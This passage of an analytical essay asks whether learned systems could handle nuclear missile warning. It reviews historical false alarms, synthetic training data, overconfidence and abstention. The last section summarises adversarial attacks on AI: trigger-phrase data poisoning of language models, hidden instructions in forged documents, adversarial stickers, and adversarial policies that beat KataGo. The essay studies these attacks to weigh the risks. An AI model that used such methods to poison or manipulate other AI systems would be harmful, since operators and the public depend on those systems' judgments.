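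Soviet procedure also provided checks against a mistaken warning. If the leadership had believed the warning, it would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even after confirmation, the leaders could have chosen not to retaliate.

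The argument from procedure is convincing because it doesn't depend on what anyone believed that night. The claim that others would have caught the error has less support. Podvig found no evidence that the General Staff considered acting, but he also says that almost no documentary record of Soviet accidents exists. Forden thought the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the reflections had produced hundreds of false missiles. According to Podvig, even that would have led only to the preliminary command.

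If Podvig is right, the main safeguard in 1983 was the practice of waiting, and it would have worked equally well with a machine in Petrov's place. Russia may have weakened that safeguard since. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use in response to "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, though Podvig doubts that launching on such data has become the preferred option.

### A research rocket over the Arctic

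On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected a rocket rising from northern Norway. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the rocket, a Black Brant XII, to study the northern lights. It was much larger than anything previously fired from that site.

Forden and colleagues show that the rocket's flight closely matched that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. By the time the rocket came into the radar's view, a burnt-out stage was trailing it at about the same distance as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The next stage matched a Trident's speed and altitude as it climbed, and the nose cone came off at about the same height as a Trident's. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. Nuclear explosions at high altitude there could have blinded Russian radars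 before a larger attack.

Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar operators. Russian satellites monitoring the American missile fields detected no launches, and Forden and colleagues infer that this persuaded the leadership that no large attack was coming. The satellites could not rule out an attack from submarines, which may be why the alert reportedly lasted about ten minutes, until the rocket was near the top of its flight. Russia has never released an official account, so the leadership's reasoning here is a reconstruction.

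President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with military leaders, but Podvig doubts it. No disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. This matters because Barrett and colleagues used this case alone to estimate a one-in-three chance of a launch in response to a false alarm in calm times. Without it, their method gives one in two, which reflects only a lack of data.

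### Where the answer was

| Alarm | What the system reported | What was happening | Who rejected it, and how fast | Where the deciding information lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | Missile attack from China | A computer was running training data | Early-warning army's command centre, 7 minutes before projected impact | Unknown; the site's commander knew the truth |
| November 1979 | Massive Soviet attack | A test scenario had reached live displays | US officers in conference, in under 6 minutes | In the satellite and radar data |
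| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles | A chip was corrupting test messages | US command posts, within minutes; 32 minutes to close | In the satellite and radar data, and in the inconsistent numbers |
| September 1983 | Five American missiles | Clouds were reflecting sunlight | Petrov, within minutes; certain after 23 | Mostly in knowledge of the world and of the system |
| January 1995 | A rocket resembling a Trident | Scientists had launched a research rocket | Unknown; about 10 minutes | Probably in satellite data and the rocket's later track; Norway's notice would have settled it |

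Only the 1983 alarm clearly took knowledge from outside the sensors to end, and even then a different sensor could have supplied the answer. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite in another orbit to watch the same missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight could not mislead both satellites at once. A computer could then check what an officer had to judge in 1983, but engineers learned what to build only after the false alarm.

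### Would a machine have done better?

In the two American cases, a deep-learning system might well have been faster than the officers. They had the deciding information from the start, yet in June 1980 they took half an hour to close the incident. Afterwards, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning, under most conditions, with data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. A program could make that comparison in a fraction of a second, with a rule an engineer could write by hand. But it would have to read the sensor data before they passed through the faulty equipment, because a deep-learning system at Strategic Air Command that relied on NORAD's messages would have received the same false 2s.

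A program with more inputs might also have rejected the other alarms. The sun's position is easy to calculate, so software could have flagged any launch report as doubtful when the sun, the satellite and the missile field lined up. But Oko's designers had chosen the sideways view to avoid reflected sunlight, and they still missed the case in which clouds reflect it. In 1995 a computer could have matched the rocket to a list of announced launches if someone had added Norway's notice to the list. If the notice went astray before it reached the operators, it might not have reached the computer either.

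Petrov's best-known reason could also be easily programmed as a rule that treats any report of only a few missiles as false. That rule would have accepted the simulated attack of November 1979, which showed hundreds. It would also have dismissed a real attack of the kind Russian officers may have feared in 1995, a single missile sent to blind the radars. Petrov got the right answer in 1983 partly because the false alarm happened to show only a few missiles.

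His doubts about the machine are harder to reproduce, and they raise the opposite possibility, that a better system would have made its operators less careful. Podvig says the poor reliability of Soviet equipment helped reduce the danger, because operators tended to read odd signals as malfunctions. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake.

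Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old system produces ten serious false alarms a decade and leaders act on one in a thousand. The chance of a mistaken launch is then about 1% a decade. A better system produces only one such alarm a decade, but leaders trust it more and act on one in fifty. The chance rises to 2%, even though the system makes a tenth as many errors. Experiments on how people defer to machines could test whether real leaders would become that much more trusting.

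Doubting warnings is also risky, because an officer who has learned to distrust the equipment may dismiss a warning of a real attack for the same reasons that Petrov dismissed a false alarm. After the June 1980 alarms, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false warnings should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

Learned software would also make it harder to find out why a warning had appeared. In June 1980 Strategic Air Command could phone NORAD, where people could check the numbers against the sensor data. Podvig asks what such a call would achieve if the screen showed an AI system's assessment and the people at NORAD didn't know how the system had produced it. They could still check whether the satellites had detected a launch. But if the satellites had detected something real and the system had misjudged what it was, they would have much less evidence to check that judgment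 against.

### What near misses can't teach

Alarms of that harder kind did happen, but they are less famous. Hart and Goldwater's list of the four threat assessment conferences held in 1979 and early 1980 contradicts Marsh's statement that the sensor sites' displays never showed a launch. In October 1979 a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines for troop training, and the projected path of one looked unusual enough to require a conference. Officers could not resolve either alarm just by finding that the sensors were blank.

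Records of a false alarm can take decades to become public. During the October alarm, William Odom, the White House aide who wrote the 1979 memo, received a call at four in the morning and wondered how to spend the four or five minutes before impact. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) published records of the episode more than forty years later. Historians disagree about the date of a better-known call, in which Odom told Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that 2,200 missiles were coming. The National Security Archive dated it to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. June fits the hour better, since the call came at three in the morning and the November alarm began shortly before nine. Before June 1980, NORAD did not keep records of false messages caused by its own computers and communications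 equipment. Its spokesmen thought such messages occurred two or three times a year.

People drew different lessons from the same events. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had evaluated the data correctly. A witness from the GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, points out that the same faults might have had worse results during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment. Officials tended to fix each fault and declare the problem solved. Seven months after the simulated attack, the faulty chip, which cost 46 cents, produced false missile warnings. The repairs that followed the two incidents cost more than $16 million.

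The largest gap in the record is that it includes only false alarms that people survived, since one that ended in nuclear war would have left few people to study it. Even without that bias, we could learn little from five alarms and no launches. If leaders launched on 45% of such alarms, there would still be a 5% chance of five in a row without a launch.

None of the five alarms coincided with a real attack. A program that labelled every warning false would have been right each time, and faster than any of the officers. The officers' success therefore can't show how well they would have recognised a real attack, and a machine that matched it would be equally untested on that point.

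## What would the system learn from, and what does it do with unfamiliar inputs?

No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so a system meant to recognise one would have no real example to learn from. Its designers would have to train it on missile tests, space launches, natural events that resemble launches, and simulated attacks. How much the missing examples matter depends on what the system is used for.

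A learned detector could train on many real examples of single launches, because NORAD logged every launch it detected and a missile on a test flight rises much like one carrying a nuclear warhead. It could also train on real harmless events, although some of the most deceptive, such as the sunlit clouds of 1983, may have happened only a few times.

A system that assesses attacks would have no real examples of a large nuclear attack to learn from. Missile tests usually involve one missile or a few, often launched from a known test range. A large attack might involve hundreds of launches within minutes, from silos and submarines that have never fired, along with jamming or explosions that blind some of the radars. Engineers could combine hundreds of recorded launches into one artificial attack, but they would have to guess how the enemy would time the launches and which sensors would still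 be working.

Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, expects that any deep-learning model for nuclear warning would have to learn largely from synthetic (computer-generated) data. She imagines a model in 2029 that has detected every test launch correctly but then falsely reports a barrage of missiles from Chinese submarines, perhaps because a routine submarine drill coincided with unusual weather. Her point that real data is scarce is much stronger for barrages than for single launches. Her hypothetical also shows why a perfect record on test launches would be poor evidence of how well a model detects barrages.

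Engineers can train a program without examples of attacks by giving it only data on ordinary activity and having it flag anything unusual. But many unusual events are harmless. Such a program would have been right to flag the unusually large Norwegian research rocket of 1995 so that officers could look closer, but the flag would not have given them a reason to launch.

### What simulated images leave out

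Researchers can measure how well simulated examples replace real ones if they have enough real images to test on. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (Liiv, Soodla and colleagues, 2026) does this for small drones seen by infrared cameras. The team generated 20,000 artificial scenes, trained three families of detector on them and tested the detectors on 3,000 real images.

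In two of the three detector families, training only on the artificial scenes did no better than training on 100 real images. The third family was almost useless with 100 real images, so the artificial scenes helped it. Every detector did better when it trained on artificial scenes first and then on the 100 real images.

Liiv and colleagues also measured how the real and simulated images differed. Real drones heat up unevenly, and a measure of sharp brightness changes across the drone was more than four times higher in the real images. Real cameras also stretch the contrast of each scene automatically, which the simulation did not reproduce. The real collections also differed substantially from one another because they came from different cameras. Replacing a warning satellite's camera could cause a similar problem, even for a network trained only on real recordings.

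Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, studied how landmine detection changes as the share of simulated images in the training data rises. They trained two detectors on drone images that combined visible light and heat, and tested them only on real images. The scores below, out of 100, reflect both how many mines a detector found and how many of its reports were false.

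| Training images | RF-DETR detector | YOLOv11 detector |
|---|---|---|
| All real | 73.1 | 71.4 |
| 70% simulated | 69.8 | 64.2 |
| All simulated | 36.5 | 23.0 |
| All the real images plus all the simulated ones | 69.8 | 76.3 |

With the better simulators, replacing half of the real images with simulated ones lowered scores by less than three points. Replacing all of them cut the scores by half or more. The losses were worst for the hardest targets. Averaged over both detectors, the score for small anti-personnel mines fell from 48.3 to 6.9. Simulated heat images were also poorer substitutes than simulated visible ones, which is a bad sign for a warning system that relies on infrared satellites.

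We can't predict the loss for missile warning from these figures. A missile's exhaust is far easier to see than a half-hidden mine, and Liiv and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes only resemble heat images and do not reproduce the physics. A military laboratory could probably do better. But both groups needed some real images to get their best results and others to measure the gap. Designers of an attack-recognition system would have no images of a real attack to use for either purpose.

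### Learning the wrong cue

Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, including accidents of how people collected the data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of the X-rays in one hospital's collection showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% in another's. A network could identify an image's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time, so it could predict pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital. In three of five comparisons, networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

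If every attack in a warning system's training data is simulated and every harmless event is real, the network can get a perfect score by learning to tell simulations from real recordings. It would then classify a real attack as harmless because the recording is real, and it would classify a simulation that leaked onto live displays, as one did in November 1979, as an attack.

Such cues are easy to find in the drone images. The largest difference Liiv and colleagues measured between real and simulated scenes was in how unevenly the brightness values were spread. If this measure follows a bell curve in both groups, it alone would be enough to tell a real image from a simulated one in about four out of five pairs, and a network can combine thousands of such differences.

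Engineers can remove this cue by simulating harmless events as well, or by inserting simulated missiles into real background recordings. The second method may introduce a new cue, such as an unnaturally clean edge around the missile, and engineers can look only for cues they already suspect.

Training may also produce a good program in one run and a bad one in the next without the designers being able to tell. Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the usual tests don't determine which of many possible programs training will produce. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained image networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary test images but varied much more on blurred or otherwise altered ones.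 They also found this pattern in networks that detect a diabetic eye disease, when the images came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

In a warning system, one network might rely mainly on a flare's brightness and another on how it moves. Both could classify 99.9% of past events correctly, but a bright reflection that does not move like a missile would fool only the first. A buyer who saw only the test results would have no reason to prefer either network.

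### Confidence on the wrong side of a boundary

Even a network that has learned sensible cues can be almost certain about an input unlike anything in its training data. A tiny invented network shows why. It measures only the brightness of a flare, on a scale where the missiles in its training data are near 4 and the clouds near 1. Training produces this rule:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 3 × brightness − 7.5

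The boundary between the two classes is at a brightness of 2.5, where z is zero and the score is 50%. A typical missile, with a brightness of 4, scores 98.9%, and a typical cloud scores 1.1%. If sunlight produces a reflection with a brightness of 10, z is 22.5 and the score is less than one part in a billion short of 100%.

No missile in the training data was nearly that bright, which is a good reason to doubt that this is a missile. But the formula doesn't measure how close an input is to the training examples. The score depends only on which side of the boundary the input falls and how far away it is, and a very strange input can be very far from the boundary.

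Larger networks, which have thousands of learned features, behave similarly. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) studied a common type of network whose calculations consist of straight-line pieces. They proved that, under mild conditions, the network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves further from the training data in almost any direction.

An input doesn't have to be extreme to get a misleading score, and better training doesn't always help. Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "missile" and "cloud", and receives a signal that would appear in one missile launch in a trillion and with one cloud in a quadrillion. Something else almost certainly produced the signal, but the classifier can only compare missiles with clouds, and a missile is a thousand times more likely to produce it. If missiles and clouds are equally common, even a perfect two-label classifier would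 report a 99.9% chance of a missile. Engineers could add a third label, "something else", but they would need examples of it for training, and nobody has thought of the dangerous ones.

Researchers have made much more progress in matching a network's confidence to its accuracy on familiar inputs. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the larger networks of that time were badly overconfident. In one test, a network's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average. Dividing the network's raw output scores (z) by a single number, chosen to fit a set of held-out examples, reduced the difference to about 1 point. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) later found that some newer designs were well calibrated without correction.

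The correction barely changes the score for the bright reflection, which stays above 99.99% after its z is divided by 2. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of correction and several alternatives on increasingly altered images. With every method, confidence became less reliable as the images moved further from the training data.

A change in conditions can also change how often a warning system raises false alarms. Radar engineers usually require the false-alarm rate to stay constant whether the background is quiet or noisy. Classical detectors achieve this by estimating the noise in each signal and adjusting for it. Diskin, Okun and Wiesel (2022), in *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate*, trained an ordinary neural network to find a target in noise whose strength could double. The network was about as accurate as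 the classical method, but its false-alarm rate changed significantly with the noise.

A simpler detector with a fixed threshold shows how large such changes can be. If the noise follows a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average, about 1 in 32,000 harmless signals sets off an alarm. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, the same threshold is only two standard deviations above the average, and about 1 in 44 harmless signals sets off an alarm.

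### Training several networks

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose scores are averaged. Each network starts from different random numbers, so it learns a slightly different boundary. The networks mostly agree on familiar inputs, but five of them might give a strange reflection scores of 99%, 97%, 85%, 20% and 10%. The average is 62%, and the wide spread is a warning that the input may be unfamiliar.

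Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles performed best in most of their tests on altered images, and that five networks gave most of the benefit. An ensemble makes good use of underspecification by revealing differences between equally accurate networks. It fails when a faulty simulation has misled all the networks in the same way, which is a common-cause error.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that are easy for people, written in groups of four close variants. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. In groups where at least three models failed, the hardest variant received 61% of the wrong answers on average. The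 expected share would have been 43% if each model's failures had fallen on random variants.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some engineers add a separate check for inputs that are too unfamiliar to classify. The simplest version flags any input that the network classifies with low confidence. It would miss the bright reflection, because the network's confidence in that classification is close to 100%.

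Another version compares the network's internal features for an input with those of its training examples, and flags the input if they are far apart. This would catch the bright reflection if the network kept brightness as a feature. But training only encourages a network to keep what helps it separate missiles from clouds. A reflection as bright as a missile, with the same apparent motion, may differ from it in ways that the network discards at an early layer, and the check would then miss it.

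A third approach is to train a model to estimate how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones, but this can miss unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained such models on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

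Yucen Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the first two kinds of check, confidence and distance, have a basic flaw because they do not measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Confidence measures whether the network can choose between its labels, and distance measures whether the input has unusual values on the features that the network happened to keep. A blurred picture of an ordinary missile can cause low confidence without being unfamiliar, and a new object can cause high confidence. They argue that larger models, more training data and ensembles do not fix this flaw.

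Despite this argument, the checks can still catch many gross changes, such as a failing camera, and a flag does little harm if someone has time to investigate. But we can't assume an input is familiar just because no check flagged it.

Even a perfect check for unfamiliar inputs couldn't distinguish a real attack from a false alarm like the one caused by cloud reflections in 1983. It would correctly flag both, because the first large missile attack in history would also be unlike anything in the training data.

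### A guarantee that depends on the past

Conformal prediction can give any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, a guaranteed error rate. Engineers choose a threshold using the network's scores on examples it did not train on. With 999 harmless events, they could set the alarm threshold at the 990th-lowest score. A new harmless event then has at most a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold.

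If the new event is of the same kind as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 10, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000. This holds regardless of how the network works.

The number of examples limits what this method can guarantee. With n harmless events, the lowest false-alarm rate above zero that it can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). The single sensor in the earlier example needed a rate of one in 1.3 million. Guaranteeing that rate would take about 1.3 million harmless events, far more than any operating record could supply. Guaranteeing that the system catches 99% of real attacks would take at least 99 real attacks. Engineers could use simulated attacks instead, but the guarantee would then cover only attacks that resemble the simulation.

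A guarantee averaged over all events would be easier to obtain but nearly worthless, because attacks are so rare that a program could satisfy it by labeling every event harmless.

The proof also fails if the new event is not of the same kind as the old ones, which could happen because of a new satellite, a change in an adversary's exercises or a crisis. Statisticians have extended the method to changing conditions. One extension gives more weight to past examples that resemble the new conditions, but it requires knowing how much more or less common each kind of input has become. Another adjusts the threshold after each error. This could work for false alarms, since with 130 serious indications a year, staff would learn the truth about two or three a week, but the first correction for a missed attack would come after the attack had landed.

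### Abstaining while the clock runs

A system abstains when it declines to judge an input and passes it to someone else. In medicine, a program that reads scans can send the difficult ones to a doctor, who may have days to look at them. In missile warning, the value of abstaining depends on how many minutes are left and what happens if nobody resolves the alarm in time.

The model of Wallace and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many alarms would still be unexplained when a launch decision is due. With an average investigation of 3.5 minutes, the share still unexplained after t minutes is e^(−t/3.5). If an attack will land in 15 minutes and a launch order needs 3, a system that abstains after one minute leaves people 11 minutes to investigate, and about 4% of alarms would still be unexplained at the deadline. If it abstains after nine minutes, people have only three minutes, and the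 share rises to 42%. Alarms that the system could not resolve will probably also take people longer than usual. If the average investigation took 7 minutes, abstaining after one minute would leave 21% of alarms unexplained.

People may also lack good information during an alarm. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, an article from the Bavarian research institute bidt, points out that the available data are usually vague, uncertain and incomplete, and concludes that staff "can only believe what the machine delivers". This conclusion is too pessimistic for a case like the November 1979 false alarm, when raw sensor data exposed the error, but it is more convincing when the sensors have detected a real object.

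If the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline, the procedure needs a default. Launching by default would let any sufficiently strange input trigger a nuclear attack. Holding fire by default avoids this, but a state that adopted automatic launching to survive a surprise attack would lose that protection whenever the attack was unlike the training data, and an enemy could try to design such an attack. Abstention is therefore most useful to a state that can wait, for example because it has submarines at sea, and such a state has the least need for an automatic launch decision.

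If the system abstains on every unfamiliar input, and every large attack is unfamiliar, people will make the launch decision in any large attack. The system would only clear routine events, which could still be useful if it gave the staff more time for the rest.

### How often frontier models guess

The strongest current language models have trained on far more varied data than any sensor network produces, so they are a good test of whether varied training data solves these problems. The available tests measure whether a model answers consistently and whether it declines questions it cannot answer correctly, though they do not use warning data.

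Kelly and colleagues asked each of their 544 questions six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

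GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated on a few questions, which it repeatedly got wrong. This is why it gave 16 correct answers in a row more than 70% of the time, the rate expected from 97.8% accuracy if its errors had been independent. Four tries at a question instead of one raised the chance of at least one correct answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Running the same model several times and taking a vote would therefore have caught almost none of its errors.

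The researchers chose questions that some earlier model had failed, so the totals exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Individual human testers answered about 91% of the original questions correctly. The kinds of error are more informative. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped little with those. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

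In 8% of the wrong answers, the models either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail the researchers had changed. A model that treated a new crisis as a repeat of a famous one would make the same mistake. The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases they got wrong.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures guessing more directly with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions that a model can decline to answer. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

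The rate varies widely between leading models. In November 2026 it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% with high effort. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort, so raising the effort setting to high nearly triples it.

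A user who looked only at accuracy could not tell how often a model's answers are wrong. Two imaginary models could both answer 79% of questions correctly, the best accuracy on the benchmark, while one guesses on 59% of the remaining questions and the other on 4%. About 14% of the answers the first model gives would be wrong, compared with 1% of the second's.

A low rate shows that a model can learn to decline, but the skill may not carry over from facts to sensor data. Declining also doesn't require much knowledge, since one of the lowest rates on the benchmark, 8%, came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

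### Broader training and known physics

Learned systems have become much better at handling changed inputs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet, with a network trained on a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both classified 76.2% of ordinary test photographs correctly. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP classified 60% correctly and the other network 25%.

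Frontier models are still improving quickly. On the consistency measure of Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% in one OpenAI model to 51% in another. GPT-6.2 Astra's later rate of 59% was measured on a revised set of questions, so it does not show that the trend reversed.

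Broad training helps largely because it leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar. A network trained on decades of infrared recordings from many satellites would have far more information about clouds, sunlight and sensor faults than the designers of Oko had. That is a strong argument for using such a network to detect launches. Broad training helps less with recognising a large attack, because no archive contains one.

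Physics can fill part of that gap. Before 2015 nobody had detected a gravitational wave, a ripple in space produced by events such as two black holes merging. Physicists had already calculated what the signal should look like, and they recognised the first one they detected. George and Huerta (2018) later trained neural networks on simulated waves added to real detector noise, and the networks found real gravitational waves in the detector recordings. So a learned system can recognise a rare event from simulated examples alone if the simulation is accurate.

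Much of missile warning also follows known laws. Gravity and air resistance determine a warhead's path once the engines stop. Engineers can also train a network to tolerate conditions they know will vary. In *CFARnet*, Diskin, Beer and colleagues (2022) penalized the network during training when its scores for harmless signals depended on the noise level. This made the false-alarm rate nearly constant, with a small loss of accuracy in some cases. The method worked because the researchers knew the noise would vary and could generate examples at every level.

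Equations predict the gravitational waves from two merging black holes, but a government planning an attack chooses the number, timing and paths of its missiles, and has good reason to choose a pattern that the other side has not simulated. Physicists could also compare their simulations with the first real signal and spend months checking it before announcing a discovery. The designers of an attack-recognition system could first compare their simulations with a real attack only while it was happening, with minutes to interpret the result.

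## Could an adversary make it see an attack that is not there, or miss a real one?

In 1983, sunlit clouds happened to trigger a false missile warning from a Soviet satellite. An adversary would look for such a failure on purpose and would need to find only one. Researchers use the term "adversarial input" for an input designed to make a learned system misread it.

Suppose a network misreads one input in a million. At the American rate of about 130 serious indications a year, it would make an error by chance about once in 7,700 years. But if an adversary has a copy of the network and tries ten million variations of an input in a laboratory, about ten of them will fool it. If the adversary then uses only those ten, the same network's error rate on the inputs it receives will be close to 100%. An adversary who can read the network's parameters can find such inputs faster than by random trial,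 by calculating which small change to an input will push the score furthest in the wrong direction, making that change and calculating again.

### Ways in, and who would use them

An adversary could most directly deceive the system by altering what its sensors detect. Armies used decoys and jamming long before deep learning, but learned systems also have weaknesses that people don't share. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a network classified it as a speed-limit sign in 85% of the video frames recorded from a moving car. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, cited this kind of weakness as a reason not to let deep learning operate independently in nuclear roles, and noted that nobody knew how to fix it.

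An adversary could instead corrupt the network's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that planting about 250 documents in a language model's training text was enough to make it produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The number hardly changed between a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion, although the larger model was trained on more than twenty times as much text. A military laboratory controls its data much more tightly than a company that collects text from the web, but many of its recordings of foreign missiles show test launches, and the country conducting a test controls what it looks like.

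If the system reads news, intercepted messages or social media, an adversary can feed it false reports. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of text, so a forged document can also contain hidden instructions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists frontier models' vulnerability to manipulation as one of the dangers of automating nuclear decisions.

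A government planning a first strike would want the system to miss the attack. It would have little reason to fake an attack by its own forces, since it would suffer the retaliation, but it might want to cause a run of harmless false alarms until the other side's crews stopped believing the system or switched it off. A third party that wants two nuclear powers to fight each other, such as a terrorist group or a state hostile to both, has the clearest motive to fake an attack.

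### Beating a Go program without playing well

The best evidence that high average skill can hide exploitable weaknesses comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones and capture each other's by surrounding them. The main experiments date from 2022 to 2024, when computers were already far better at the game than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as its win rate rose. It learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

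The attacker first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without look-ahead, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

When the researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, the attacker found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo normally checks its moves by looking ahead, and at 4,096 positions per move it is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour a move on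 a powerful home computer.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring. The attacker was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

### Repairs that held until someone attacked them

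KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that looked ahead at only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo looking ahead at 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

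Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. In the first, they trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. The lower figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work published by the research group FAR.AI.

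| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on the December attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
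| Defender after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the arms-race defender in 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. However, each repair protected against little beyond the attacks the defender had practised against. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. An attacker exploiting it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

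KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, suggested that the repairs generalise so badly because the program has little data on rings and what it has learned about ordinary groups doesn't carry over to them. Rings come in an enormous number of variants, depending on their size, the stones inside them and the groups around them, and they almost never arise when the program plays against itself. A human beginner can learn to defend against the trick from a short explanation.

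A later design by Ju, Wu and colleagues, which combines both types of network, looks more promising. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), they tested it on 24 recorded games by the original attacker, and the estimated chance that the attack would succeed fell from 70% to 24%. But they did not train a new attacker against it, and KataGo's May 2023 version had also looked safe against the original attacker.

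Attacking a missile-warning network would be harder than attacking a Go program in some ways and easier in others. The Go attackers could practise against the real program as often as they liked, and each game gave them a hundred or more moves in which to set a trap. But Go has fixed rules and only a few hundred legal moves at a time, and a program that learns by playing games trains against an opponent trying to beat it. A network trained on recordings of test launches and weather would not have had even that preparation.

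### Hardened image classifiers in 2026

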